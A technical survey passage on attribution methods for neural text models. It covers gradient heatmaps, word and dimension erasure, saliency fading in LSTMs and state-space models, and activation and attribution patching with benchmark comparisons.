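A saliency score is useful only if it picks out what the network relied on. Li and colleagues (2015) found a sentence where the gradient clearly failed to do this, and they showed the failure with a check that anyone can repeat.

### Gradients on three sentences about a movie

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. Their accuracies on whole sentences were:

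| Network | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

Li and colleagues then drew gradient heatmaps for three negative sentences containing "hate". In "I hate the movie", every network had its largest gradients on "hate". The gradients on the other words were smaller in the LSTM than in the plain network, and close to zero in the bidirectional LSTM. They attributed this to the gates, which can keep irrelevant material out of the memory. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out in all three networks, although seven words follow it. The plain network also had large gradients on words that carry no sentiment.

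The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The plain network labelled it very negative, even though the gradients were large on the second clause and almost absent on the first. From the heatmap alone, a reader would guess that "hate" had little effect and that the label would be positive. But when Li and colleagues ran "though the plot is interesting" through the network by itself, the network labelled it positive with high confidence, so the full sentence's negative label must have come from the first clause.

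Running the second clause alone amounts to erasing the first, so here the gradient and the erasure give conflicting results for the same network and sentence. The erasure better explains where the label came from. Li and colleagues similarly wrote that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and might not suffice for highly nonlinear cases.

They also considered a vanishing gradient as the cause, but doubted it because the network had evidently used the first clause. A network can still use a word whose gradient has vanished, though. For example, a single hidden unit with $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ that starts near −1 settles at −0.995 and stays there. The slope of tanh at that point is about 0.01, so each step multiplies the derivative by about 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. After the five words of "though the plot is interesting", the derivative has shrunk to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of its original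 size, while the stored value hasn't changed.

We don't know whether this happened in their network, since they didn't examine the slopes of its hidden units. But the second and third sentences both begin with "I hate the movie", so the plain network's hidden states are identical through "movie", and so is the derivative of the fourth hidden state with respect to "hate". Whatever made "hate" fade in one heatmap and not in the other must therefore have happened as the network processed the words after "movie".

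On the third sentence, the LSTM's gradients concentrated on the first clause, while the bidirectional LSTM's covered both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Li and colleagues took the LSTM's sharper heatmaps as a reason for its success. But if the plain network's heatmap misrepresents what that network relied on, comparing it with the LSTM's can't show that the LSTM relied on better words.

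They also tried a score that needs no derivative, the squared distance between a word's embedding and the average embedding of the sentence. Sentiment words stood out on this measure too. But the score doesn't use the class score or the recurrent layers, so it can only show that training gave a word an unusual embedding.

The paper also tested an autoencoder, an LSTM that encodes a sentence as a vector and then reconstructs the sentence from it. Li and colleagues trained it on 4 million English sentences. For each word it generated, they averaged the size of the gradient over the 1,000 dimensions of each input word and each word already generated. When the network generated "hate", the gradients were largest around "hate" in the input, so the heatmap showed an alignment between input and output that had not been built into the network.

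Later in the sentence, the gradients on the input shrank. When the network output "boring", the gradients were larger for "plot" and "is", which it had just output, than for "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues concluded that the network was now predicting mostly from its own recent words. That may be partly right, but "plot is" fits "interesting" as well as "boring", so the small gradient on the input word may again understate how much the prediction depended on it.

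### Single dimensions in word taggers

In 2016 Li and colleagues turned to erasure, using it to score individual dimensions of word embeddings. They set a dimension to zero in the input of a trained network and averaged the relative change in loss. Their taggers were feedforward networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each. They used 50-dimensional embeddings pretrained with word2vec or GloVe, two methods that learn embeddings from large amounts of raw text. Besides part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition and chunking, they trained networks to predict properties of single words, such as prefix, suffix and frequency.

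With word2vec, several dimensions mattered and some tasks shared them. Part-of-speech tagging and chunking, for example, both depended on dimension 34. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated nearly every task. Li and colleagues removed it and trained new networks on the remaining 49 dimensions, and now dimension 26 dominated. Only when they removed both did the importance spread over many dimensions. Yet the tagging accuracy never fell:

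| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Named entities (accuracy) | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Chunking (accuracy) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.3% |
| Word frequency (squared error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

The last row suggests that the two dimensions encode word frequency. Predicting a word's frequency was the only task that became clearly harder without them, with an error 18% higher. Word frequency also correlated with the values of dimension 31 ($R^2 = 0.55$) and, more weakly, with those of dimension 26 ($R^2 = 0.27$). Word2vec has no such dimensions, presumably because it skips many occurrences of common words during training. Its error on the frequency task was 1.059, three times that of GloVe.

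Zeroing a dimension in a trained network tests whether that network uses it, while removing the dimension and retraining tests whether the task needs it. The trained network relied heavily on dimension 31, but tagging did not need it because other dimensions held enough of the same information. A high erasure score therefore applies only to one set of trained weights. Retraining is necessary to find out which inputs a task requires, but it can't explain a decision made by the original network because it produces a different one.

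Setting dimensions to zero may also have inflated the scores, because this changes the input more when a dimension's values lie far from zero than when they are small. Replacing each dimension with its average would have separated this effect from real dependence.

Li and colleagues also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout flattened the importance scores for both kinds of embedding. With GloVe, dimensions 31 and 26 then stood out only in predicting frequency. But dropout also lowered part-of-speech accuracy to 85.7%.

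They applied the same erasure to the hidden units of the part-of-speech tagger. In the input layer a few dimensions had very high scores, while in the higher layers the scores were lower and more even. They concluded that the decision is more robust to losing any single unit in the higher layers. The lower scores don't make those layers less important, because everything the tagger uses passes through each of them. Low scores for all the units of a layer may only mean that the units are redundant, as words can be.

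In *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network*, Chawla, Sahu and Anand (2017) extended word erasure from these non-recurrent taggers to recurrent networks that tag named entities. They replaced a word's embedding with a random vector and measured the relative rise in the loss for the whole sentence's tags. Their formula subtracts in the order that the tables of Li and colleagues imply, so an erasure that raises the loss gets a positive score.

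In a sentence about a Czech political party, an opening bracket scored 9.4 and a comma 8.4, while "ruling" scored 2.5 and "vice-chairman" 1.4. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the bracket scored highly because brackets often appear near the names of organisations. Since the loss covers every tag in the sentence, we can't tell from the score which name the bracket helped with.

For this reason they built a second measure, which scores one name at a time and separates the words to its left from those to its right. On this measure, "minister" directly before "Margaret Thatcher" scored 112 in the LSTM and 240 in the plain network. With eleven words between "minister" and "Paul Keating", the score was 2.6 in the LSTM and 0.16 in the plain network. This pattern fits the usual view that LSTMs keep distant context better. But the measure divides by quantities that can be close to zero, so a score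 of 240 may reflect a tiny denominator more than a strong effect.

### Which words the sentiment networks needed

For sentiment, Li and colleagues trained the same three kinds of network as in 2015, this time reaching five-class accuracies of 45.3% for the plain network, 50.1% for the LSTM and 52.6% for the bidirectional LSTM. They erased each word from the test examples that contained it and averaged the scores:

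| Word | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| worst | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| hated | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| love | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Sentiment words scored highest in all three networks, which is some evidence that the networks had learned the task sensibly. Li and colleagues also argued that the more accurate networks were more sensitive to sentiment words, again because of their gates. Most words fit this pattern, though "hated" mattered more in the plain network than in the LSTM.

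This comparison is unreliable because the relative measure favors confident networks. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network. Suppose, for illustration, that the LSTM initially gave the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the plain network gave it 0.75. Those scores would then mean that the probability fell to 0.35 in the LSTM and 0.29 in the plain network. A thirtyfold difference in score can therefore correspond to fairly similar falls in probability. Scores for rare words are also less reliable, since a word that occurs in only one test sentence takes its whole score from that sentence.

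Li and colleagues used negative scores, which mark words the network does better without, to find errors. This is probably the paper's most practical result. The lowest score in the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word cut the loss by 90%, which would raise the probability of the correct label from 0.1, for example, to 0.79.

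The failures fell into four patterns. Some sentiment words describe the film's content rather than its quality, such as "shame" in a sentence about what a film evokes. Others change their meaning in context, like "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Some appear in hypothetical or ironic statements, such as "i should be enjoying this", and the rest are in the less important clause of a sentence with "but" or "though". A developer could collect sentences that fit each pattern and use them as tests.

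These lists need some cleaning before use. The plain network's list includes "brimful" and "hmm", each from a test sentence containing only that word and a full stop. Erasing the word leaves only the full stop, which the network apparently labels neutral, and that happens to be the correct label. The bidirectional LSTM's list includes "comedy" in "a pleasant romantic comedy", which fits none of the four patterns. The method also requires the correct label, so it can help explain errors on a labelled test set but can't detect them in new text.

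### Flipping the label of a hotel review

Li and colleagues searched TripAdvisor reviews for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Each review rates several aspects of a hotel, and they used the ratings for service, location, rooms and value. Guests who like the rooms tend to like everything else too, so a network could predict the rooms rating well from the overall sentiment of the review. To counter this, they chose for each aspect the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others.

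Li and colleagues compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, which uses attention over words and over sentences. In the four sample reviews they printed, the policy removed fewer words to change the memory network's label than to change the LSTM's. The words removed for the memory network mostly concerned the right aspect, while those removed for the LSTM included some passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues concluded that the memory network was the better model and easier to interpret.

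On rooms, the LSTM got 29.8% right and the memory network 39.4%, while a linear classifier that used word pairs got 41.1%. The linear classifier beat the LSTM on all four aspects and matched or beat the memory network on three. The LSTM's low accuracy suggests two possible reasons for its untidy explanations, and four reviews are too few to tell which is right. The network may really have based its room ratings on remarks about the staff, in which case the explanations are faithful. Or the search may have gone badly, because the policy gets less useful information when the classifier's internal representations are poor.

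### Putting the scores to other uses

In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) trained a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, to judge whether requests on Wikipedia were polite. Their gradient heatmaps highlighted "help" even more than "please" and "could you", and "somebody" also stood out. The requests that activated individual units most strongly pointed to two signs of impoliteness that an older system with hand-written features had missed: indefinite pronouns such as "somebody", and punctuation such as "???".

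Aubakirova and Bansal then added these two features to the older system and dropped its existing pronoun features, which had looked unimportant. Its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8%, compared with 85.8% for the network. About half of the gain came from dropping the old features. The test could have failed, so it is good evidence that the patterns help to predict politeness, but the network may not have used them in any particular decision.

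Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, used scores to label words without any word-level training data. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to classify whole sentences, for example as certain or uncertain, and then checked whether its word scores matched the words that annotators had marked. One score was the size of the gradient at each word. The other was the attention weight before normalisation. The figures below are mean average precision, which is high when the marked words rank above the others:

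| Task | Gradient | Attention | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in scientific text | 80.4 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Errors in learners' English | 44.5 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| Negative sentiment in tweets | 51.0 | 54.4 | 44.2 |
| Positive sentiment in tweets | 53.9 | 56.5 | 47.6 |

Attention did best on every task, but Rei and Søgaard had added two terms to the training loss that pushed the attention scores to behave like word labels, and no such term shaped the gradients. On the uncertainty task, the gradient also did slightly worse than a baseline that counts how often a word or phrase appears in positive sentences. All of these figures measure plausibility, which is agreement with annotators, and one of Rei and Søgaard's examples shows the limit of that measure. The network trained to find positive tweets gave "disappointing" a high attention score, presumably because the word is good evidence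 that a tweet is not positive.

The attention result didn't carry over directly to transformers. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) put the same attention module on top of the transformer RoBERTa, and the module's precision on uncertainty was only 20.0. The lower layers had already spread the information over all the words, so the module gave nearly every word the same high score. Squaring the scores before normalising them concentrated the scores on fewer words and raised precision to 91.2.

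Training can also act on the gradients themselves. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, penalised a network whenever a word that ought to support the label had a negative gradient. With $m_t = 1$ for such words and 0 for the rest, the training loss becomes

$$L + \lambda \sum_t \max\Big(0,\; -m_t \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,j}}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the network's prediction, $e_{t,j}$ is dimension $j$ of word $t$'s embedding, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They added similar terms for two intermediate layers. The tasks were detecting events in news text and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a fill-in-the-blank question. In place of human explanations they used the words that name the event or fill the blank.

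Accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points on all four datasets, but the gradients changed far more. Before the treatment, between 48% and 62% of the marked words had a positive summed gradient; afterwards, at least 98% did. Ghaeini and colleagues then removed the marked words to test whether the networks depended on them. On one event dataset, the share of events that the network found dropped by 41%, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. On one of the question datasets, the drops were 62% for the treated network and 60% for the ordinary one. The networks relied only a little more on the marked words, although their gradients had gone from near chance to near perfect, so it's evidently much easier to train a network to have the right gradients than to make it depend on the right words.

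### What larger comparisons found

Li and colleagues' experiments are early work on small networks, and many of their conclusions rest on a single heatmap. Arras and colleagues later ran a quantitative comparison on the same sentiment data. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a broader study, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, which used a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT for each of film reviews, tweets and natural language inference. They trained every network five times and averaged five measures of quality, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

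Gradient methods scored best overall and erasure worst, as long as the gradients were reduced to one number per word with the norm. The signed average often did badly, especially for gradient × input. The gap between gradients and erasure also depended on the network and the task. On film reviews, the gradient norm scored 0.69 for BERT and erasure 0.32, while for the LSTM they scored 0.58 and 0.59. On the other two tasks, Atanasova and colleagues found that the LSTM's gradients scored slightly higher than erasure for tweets (0.70 against 0.68) and much higher for natural language inference (0.80 against 0.61).

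Gradient scores have done worse on short sentences with newer language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring fifth of the words, deleted the rest, and checked whether the prediction survived better than with random selections of the same size. On short sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, gradient scores beat the random selections between 41% and 56% of the time, and less than half the time for five of the seven models. In many of the failures, the highest scores went to function words at the start of the sentence, such as "a". Gradient scores did much better on long film reviews, where they beat the random selections 91% of the time for one model.

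Basu and Chakraborty also found that changing how words are removed can reverse the result. On natural language inference, one model's attention scores beat random selections 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but 43% of the time when they were replaced with words from other examples.

Agreement between methods is not a reliable substitute for such tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checked this on sentences from the same treebank, using the small language model GPT-2. It scored the model's internal features instead of words, and compared the scores with the effect of intervening on each feature. The attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects. They also identified which features had changed when a sentiment word was added to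 a sentence, but did hardly better than chance when one was removed.

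## Scoring hidden states in a recurrent network

The methods for scoring a word also work on a hidden state. We can take the derivative of the class score $S$ with respect to the hidden state $h_t$ instead of an embedding, or replace $h_t$ with a reference value and rerun the rest of the network. The result is harder to interpret than a word's score.

### What a hidden state's score refers to

"Hate" has the same embedding in every sentence, so a high score for that embedding is a result about the word itself. The numbers in a hidden state have no such fixed meaning. A unit may have the value 0.8 after "hate" in one sentence and after "the" in another. If we train the network again from a different random start, the same unit may respond to something else.

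A hidden state also mixes words, so its score is a score for the sentence so far. If the classifier uses only the last hidden state of "I hate the movie", all the information about the sentence passes through that state, and erasing it can change the class score drastically even if "movie" had no effect. To score "movie" itself, we have to score its embedding, which enters the network only at the last step.

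We also have to say which derivative we mean. Suppose the classifier uses the hidden states at all positions, as it does with attention. Then $h_t$ affects the class score directly, and it also affects $h_{t+1}$, which affects the class score in turn. The direct derivative $\partial S/\partial h_t$ holds the later states fixed, while the total derivative lets them change:

$$\frac{dS}{dh_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t} + \frac{dS}{dh_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}$$

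For example, suppose a network has two hidden states of one number each, with class score $S = 0.3h_1 + 0.5h_2$ and $h_2 = 0.8h_1 + 0.2$. If $h_1 = 1$, then $h_2 = 1$ and $S = 0.8$. The direct derivative for $h_1$ is 0.3, and the total derivative is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. For $h_2$, both are 0.5. If we multiply each derivative by the value of its state, the direct scores add up to 0.8, which equals $S$. The total scores add up to 1.2, because the scores for $h_1$ and $h_2$ both include the 0.4 that $h_1$ contributes through $h_2$.

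The total derivative measures how the output would respond to a change in $h_1$, while the direct derivative shows which hidden states the classifier gets its information from directly. Backpropagation normally returns the total derivative. When the classifier takes only the last hidden state as input, the direct derivative is zero for all the others, so only the total derivative is useful.

An LSTM carries a cell state $c_t$ alongside the hidden state $h_t$. Changing $h_t$ alone changes the gates and the candidate at the next word but leaves $c_t$ as it was. If the output gate is nearly closed at "hate", the hidden state there is close to zero and may get a low score, even though the cell state holds the information for later. So it's safer to score the cell state as well, or to treat the two as a pair.

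### Why saliency fades over a long sentence

Suppose the classifier reads the last hidden state $h_T$ of an LSTM. A small change in the cell state at word $t$ reaches the next cell state multiplied by $f_{t+1}$, the one after that multiplied by $f_{t+1} \odot f_{t+2}$, and so on. If we ignore the fact that the gates and candidates also depend on earlier hidden states, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_t} \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T} \odot o_T \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_T) \odot \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s$$

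Only the product of forget gates depends on the distance between word $t$ and the end of the sequence. Over 20 steps, forget gates of 0.99 leave 0.82 of the derivative, gates of 0.9 leave 0.12, and gates of 0.5 leave about one millionth.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They expanded the derivative of each hidden state with respect to the one before, and dropped every term that contains a recurrent weight matrix. Those terms vanish over many steps if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, which roughly means that multiplying by the matrix repeatedly shrinks a vector. This left

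$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

This reduced formula makes the fading look much faster than it is on the route through the cell states. It multiplies by the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, but on that route they apply only once, when the information leaves the memory. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a memory entry of 0.5 throughout, the reduced formula leaves about six billionths after 20 steps, while the route through the cell states leaves 0.32.

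Both calculations leave out the routes through the gates and the candidate, which can strengthen the derivative or partly cancel it. A trained network's weights also may not satisfy the eigenvalue condition. Knowing how much saliency fades in a particular network therefore requires computing the full derivative.

### Finding a box in noise

Ismail and colleagues tested the fading on artificial data, where they knew which inputs mattered. Each example started as random noise, with 100 numbers at each of 100 time steps. In one block of the data, called a box, they added 1 to every number for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Nothing outside the box distinguished the classes. They placed the box early (the first 30 steps), in the middle (steps 30 to 70) or late (the last 30 steps).

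They trained several networks on each version and measured the overlap between the gradient map and the data. The overlap can range from 0 to 1, but it compares the map with the absolute size of every input, noise included, so even a map that marked the box perfectly would score well below 1. Each cell below gives the accuracy and then the overlap:

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
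|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The middle box is stronger evidence that the LSTM's map failed than the early box. The LSTM got 98.6% right with the middle box, which it could only do by using the box, yet the map's overlap with it was zero to three decimal places. The map also missed the early box completely, but the LSTM was close to chance on that task. It had not learned to use the early box, so a map with nothing there may be correct.

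The bidirectional LSTM's poor accuracy on the early box is odd, because its right-to-left half reads the early steps last. The result would make sense if the classifier took the outputs of both halves at the final time step, when the right-to-left half has read only one input.

Max pooling keeps the largest value of each hidden unit over all time steps, so the classifier has a short path to every part of the input. Accuracy was almost perfect, but the overlap stayed near zero even for the late box, so fading over time can't be the whole explanation. Max pooling also sends each unit's gradient back to a single time step, so the map is unlikely to cover a whole box.

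Ismail and colleagues' own remedy changes the network. In input-cell attention, the LSTM no longer receives only the current input $x_t$ at step $t$. A small attention network looks at all the inputs so far, collected in a matrix $X_t$, and computes several weighted averages of them:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ holds one set of weights over the time steps. The LSTM then receives $M_t$ in place of $x_t$, although the experiments used the average of the rows of $M_t$. The last step therefore has a direct connection to every earlier input, so the gradient doesn't have to travel back through the whole sequence. When only the last 10 steps had the attention, saliency lasted longer than in the ordinary LSTM but still faded.

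The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 wherever the box was. But when the box moved from example to example, the network with input-cell attention got only 77.6% right, against 100% for the one with attention over hidden states. In every case the better map also comes from a different network, so we can't use it to learn what the ordinary LSTM had relied on.

### When a low score is correct

Arras and colleagues argue that an LSTM memory cell whose forget gate is at or near 1 adds up its inputs. An error at the end of the sequence then sends the same signal back to every step, so the first word can get as much credit as the last. They call this uniform credit assignment and regard it as the LSTM's main advantage over plain recurrent networks, which favour recent inputs.

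The two positions are compatible because the forget gates determine how credit is spread across the words. With forget gates at 0.99, the credit is nearly uniform over a 20-word sentence, and at 0.5 it's almost all on the last few words. The gate values depend on the trained network, and anyone with access to it can print them to check which case applies.

If the forget gates cause the fading, the low score may also be accurate. On the route through the cell states, the memory stored at word $t$ and its derivative shrink by the same factor. After 20 steps with a forget gate of 0.9, both have dropped to 12%, so the final memory retains little of that word and its score should be low.

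There are at least two possible explanations for the middle box. One is saturation, as may have happened in the plain recurrent network whose heatmap missed "hate". The other is that the box contains many numbers that all push the same way. With forget gates of 0.9, something stored at the end of the box would keep only 4% of its strength by the end of the sequence, so each number in the box would matter far less than a number in the last step. But the box could still decide the class, because its numbers add up while the noise in the last steps largely cancels out. The gradient would then correctly show that each number has a small effect, but understate the effect of the whole box. Adding up gradient × input over the box would show that combined effect.

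Ismail and colleagues also ran a test on real data that comes closer to showing whether low saliency scores are due to the method or the model. They trained networks to recognise from brain scans which task a person was performing, then removed the 10% of inputs with the highest saliency. The ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell by 2% when they removed the inputs with the highest saliency in that network, but by 6% when they removed those with the highest saliency in the network with input-cell attention. So the ordinary LSTM relied on inputs that its own gradient map had missed, and the low scores in this test were a fault of the method.

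The scans in this test covered both the task and a rest period after it. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained nothing useful. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top inputs came from the rest period.

### Measuring influence without a gradient

The same fading appears in state-space models such as Mamba, a newer family of recurrent networks. These update their hidden state with matrices that multiply the old state and the new input $u_t$, and a third matrix reads out the result:

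$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, used controllability, a measure from control theory of how far an input can steer a system's state. They first measured how strongly each part of an image affected the final hidden state. This requires multiplying all the matrices $A$ between that part and the final state, which shrinks the result for early inputs, an effect they call "vanishing influence". The high scores were concentrated in the corners of the image, where the network's scans begin and end.

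Their classifier, however, averages the outputs from all positions rather than using the final state. Their second measure so adds up the effect of each input on its own output, which they call direct influence, and on every later output, which they call propagated influence. An early input affects distant outputs weakly, but it affects more outputs than a later input does. The measure still consists of derivatives, and it treats the matrices as fixed, although in Mamba they depend on the input. This is the same omission as holding an LSTM's gates fixed. The measure also adds up the sizes of the effects, so effects that would cancel in the average count in full.

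Only their third measure avoids derivatives. When $A$ is diagonal, so that each entry of the state has its own decay factor $a$, the influence of an input on that entry is

$$\frac{C^2 B^2}{1 - a^2}$$

where $B$ and $C$ are the weights into and out of the entry. The denominator rewards long memory. With equal weights, an entry with $a = 0.99$ scores about 50 and one with $a = 0.5$ scores 1.3. The formula is quick to compute, but the class score doesn't appear in it, and it assumes that the current decay factor continues forever. It shows how much an input could affect the network's state and output, which is different from how much it affected a particular decision.

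Mabrok and Zafari's evidence is weaker than their claim that controllability is "faithful by construction". They tested the second measure on three sets of medical images and judged the maps by whether they looked sensible. They suggest using the approach on language models but did not try it.

### Erasing and replacing a hidden state

Erasure avoids the problem of flat slopes, but it needs a value to replace the hidden state. Zero has a precise meaning if the network starts from a hidden state of zero, as plain recurrent networks usually do. Zeroing $h_t$ then restarts the network, which gives the same output as deleting the first $t$ words. When Li and colleagues ran "though the plot is interesting" by itself, they were in effect zeroing the hidden state at "movie". In an LSTM we would also have to zero the cell state.

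Setting a single hidden unit to zero is often a poor way to erase it, as it is for an embedding dimension whose values lie far from zero. If a unit averages 0.7 and is at 0.75 in a given sentence, setting it to zero moves it by 0.75, while setting it to its average moves it by only 0.05. The layer-by-layer scores that Li and colleagues obtained by zeroing hidden units are open to this objection.

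A common solution, called activation patching, is to take the replacement from another input. For example, researchers can run the network on "I love the movie", save the hidden states, and copy some of them into the run on "I hate the movie". Copying the entire hidden state of a plain recurrent network after the second word is uninformative, because the remaining words are the same and the output is exactly that of "I love the movie". Copying one unit shows how much that unit alone contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

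Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this kind of replacement in *MIB* because it gives each part a value that the part would take on some input. They also point out that the choice of second input largely defines the task. Comparing "hate" with "love" tests how the network represents sentiment, while comparing it with "watched" tests how the network represents having an opinion at all. The combination of values can still be abnormal, since one unit's value now comes from a different sentence than the rest.

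### Estimating many replacements at once

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for every part, which becomes expensive in a model with many thousands of parts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. Let $a$ be the part's value in the original run, $a'$ its value in the second run, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. Then

$$S(a + \delta) - S(a) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial a} \cdot \delta$$

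This estimate is gradient × activation difference. If the replacement is zero, $\delta = -a$ and the estimate is gradient × input with the sign reversed, because it measures the effect of removing the part.

The estimate is exact if $S$ is a linear function of $a$, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the saturated example $S = \tanh(3a)$, going from $a = 1$ to $a = 0$ gives an estimate of −0.03, while the true effect is −0.995. Going from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ gives an estimate of 3, about three times the true effect, because the slope at 0 is 3.

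Studies of language models have found both kinds of error. These models are transformers, so the parts being scored are usually attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side in a layer), the hidden units between attention layers, or the connections among them. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections correlated only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which the method misses parts that matter, including saturated attention, where the gradient is close to zero.

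*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error in the linear estimate to the layers after the part. The largest term that the estimate leaves out is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the part. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, which comes from the part's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature made the estimates worse.

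The estimates were compared with exact effects on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one GPT-2 example, an attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate.

Adding the missing second-derivative term takes only one more backward pass. Splitting the replacement into five steps and correcting each one is even more accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the error from 20% to 4% on identifying which of two people received something, but only from 53% to 49% on recalling facts. In one case, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

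Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the estimation errors on a single prompt have the same sign. So they measured a small sample of parts exactly and added the sample's median error to the estimates they had not checked. They spent the rest of their measurement budget on the parts with the largest estimates. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the whole budget on the largest estimates.

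Attribution patching that is accurate on one model may not be accurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative. Patching at least a few dozen parts exactly, including some with low estimates, is a worthwhile check before relying on these scores.

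### How well the scores pick out the parts that matter

Even exact scores for single parts may not identify the group of parts that a model needs. Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to test this on four language models, with tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They keep the highest-scoring parts, replace the rest with their values from a second input, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They repeat this for many fractions of the model, from 0.1% to all of it. One of their two summary measures is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best.

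On this measure, random scores got 0.75 for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, attribution patching of connections got 0.03, and exact patching got 0.02. But for Qwen 2.5, exact patching got 0.49 and attribution patching got 0.15, while a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients does, got 0.02. Exact patching may have done worse here because it runs so slowly that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. They also suggest a more basic reason, that replacing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Erasing words one at a time has the same problem when the words back each other up.

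The replacement value mattered too. For GPT-2, attribution patching got 0.03 with values from a second input but 0.29 with averages. This comparison favours the second input, since the test itself also used replacement values from a second input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several scoring methods worked particularly well, as did discarding parts whose effects were unstable.

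Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking directly. Every part starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ parts with the highest scores, and blends the others towards their values from a second input. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model still gives its original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method has to find one ranking that works for every $k$. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient in the first step is a form of gradient × activation difference, so the learned method starts from that simpler one and improves on it. But it produces one ranking for a whole set of examples, so it doesn't explain individual decisions.

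The method leads MIB's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores use the benchmark's other measure, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the selected parts are kept, averaged over selections of different sizes. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit. A method whose selections matched the full model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means the selected parts favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the method leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

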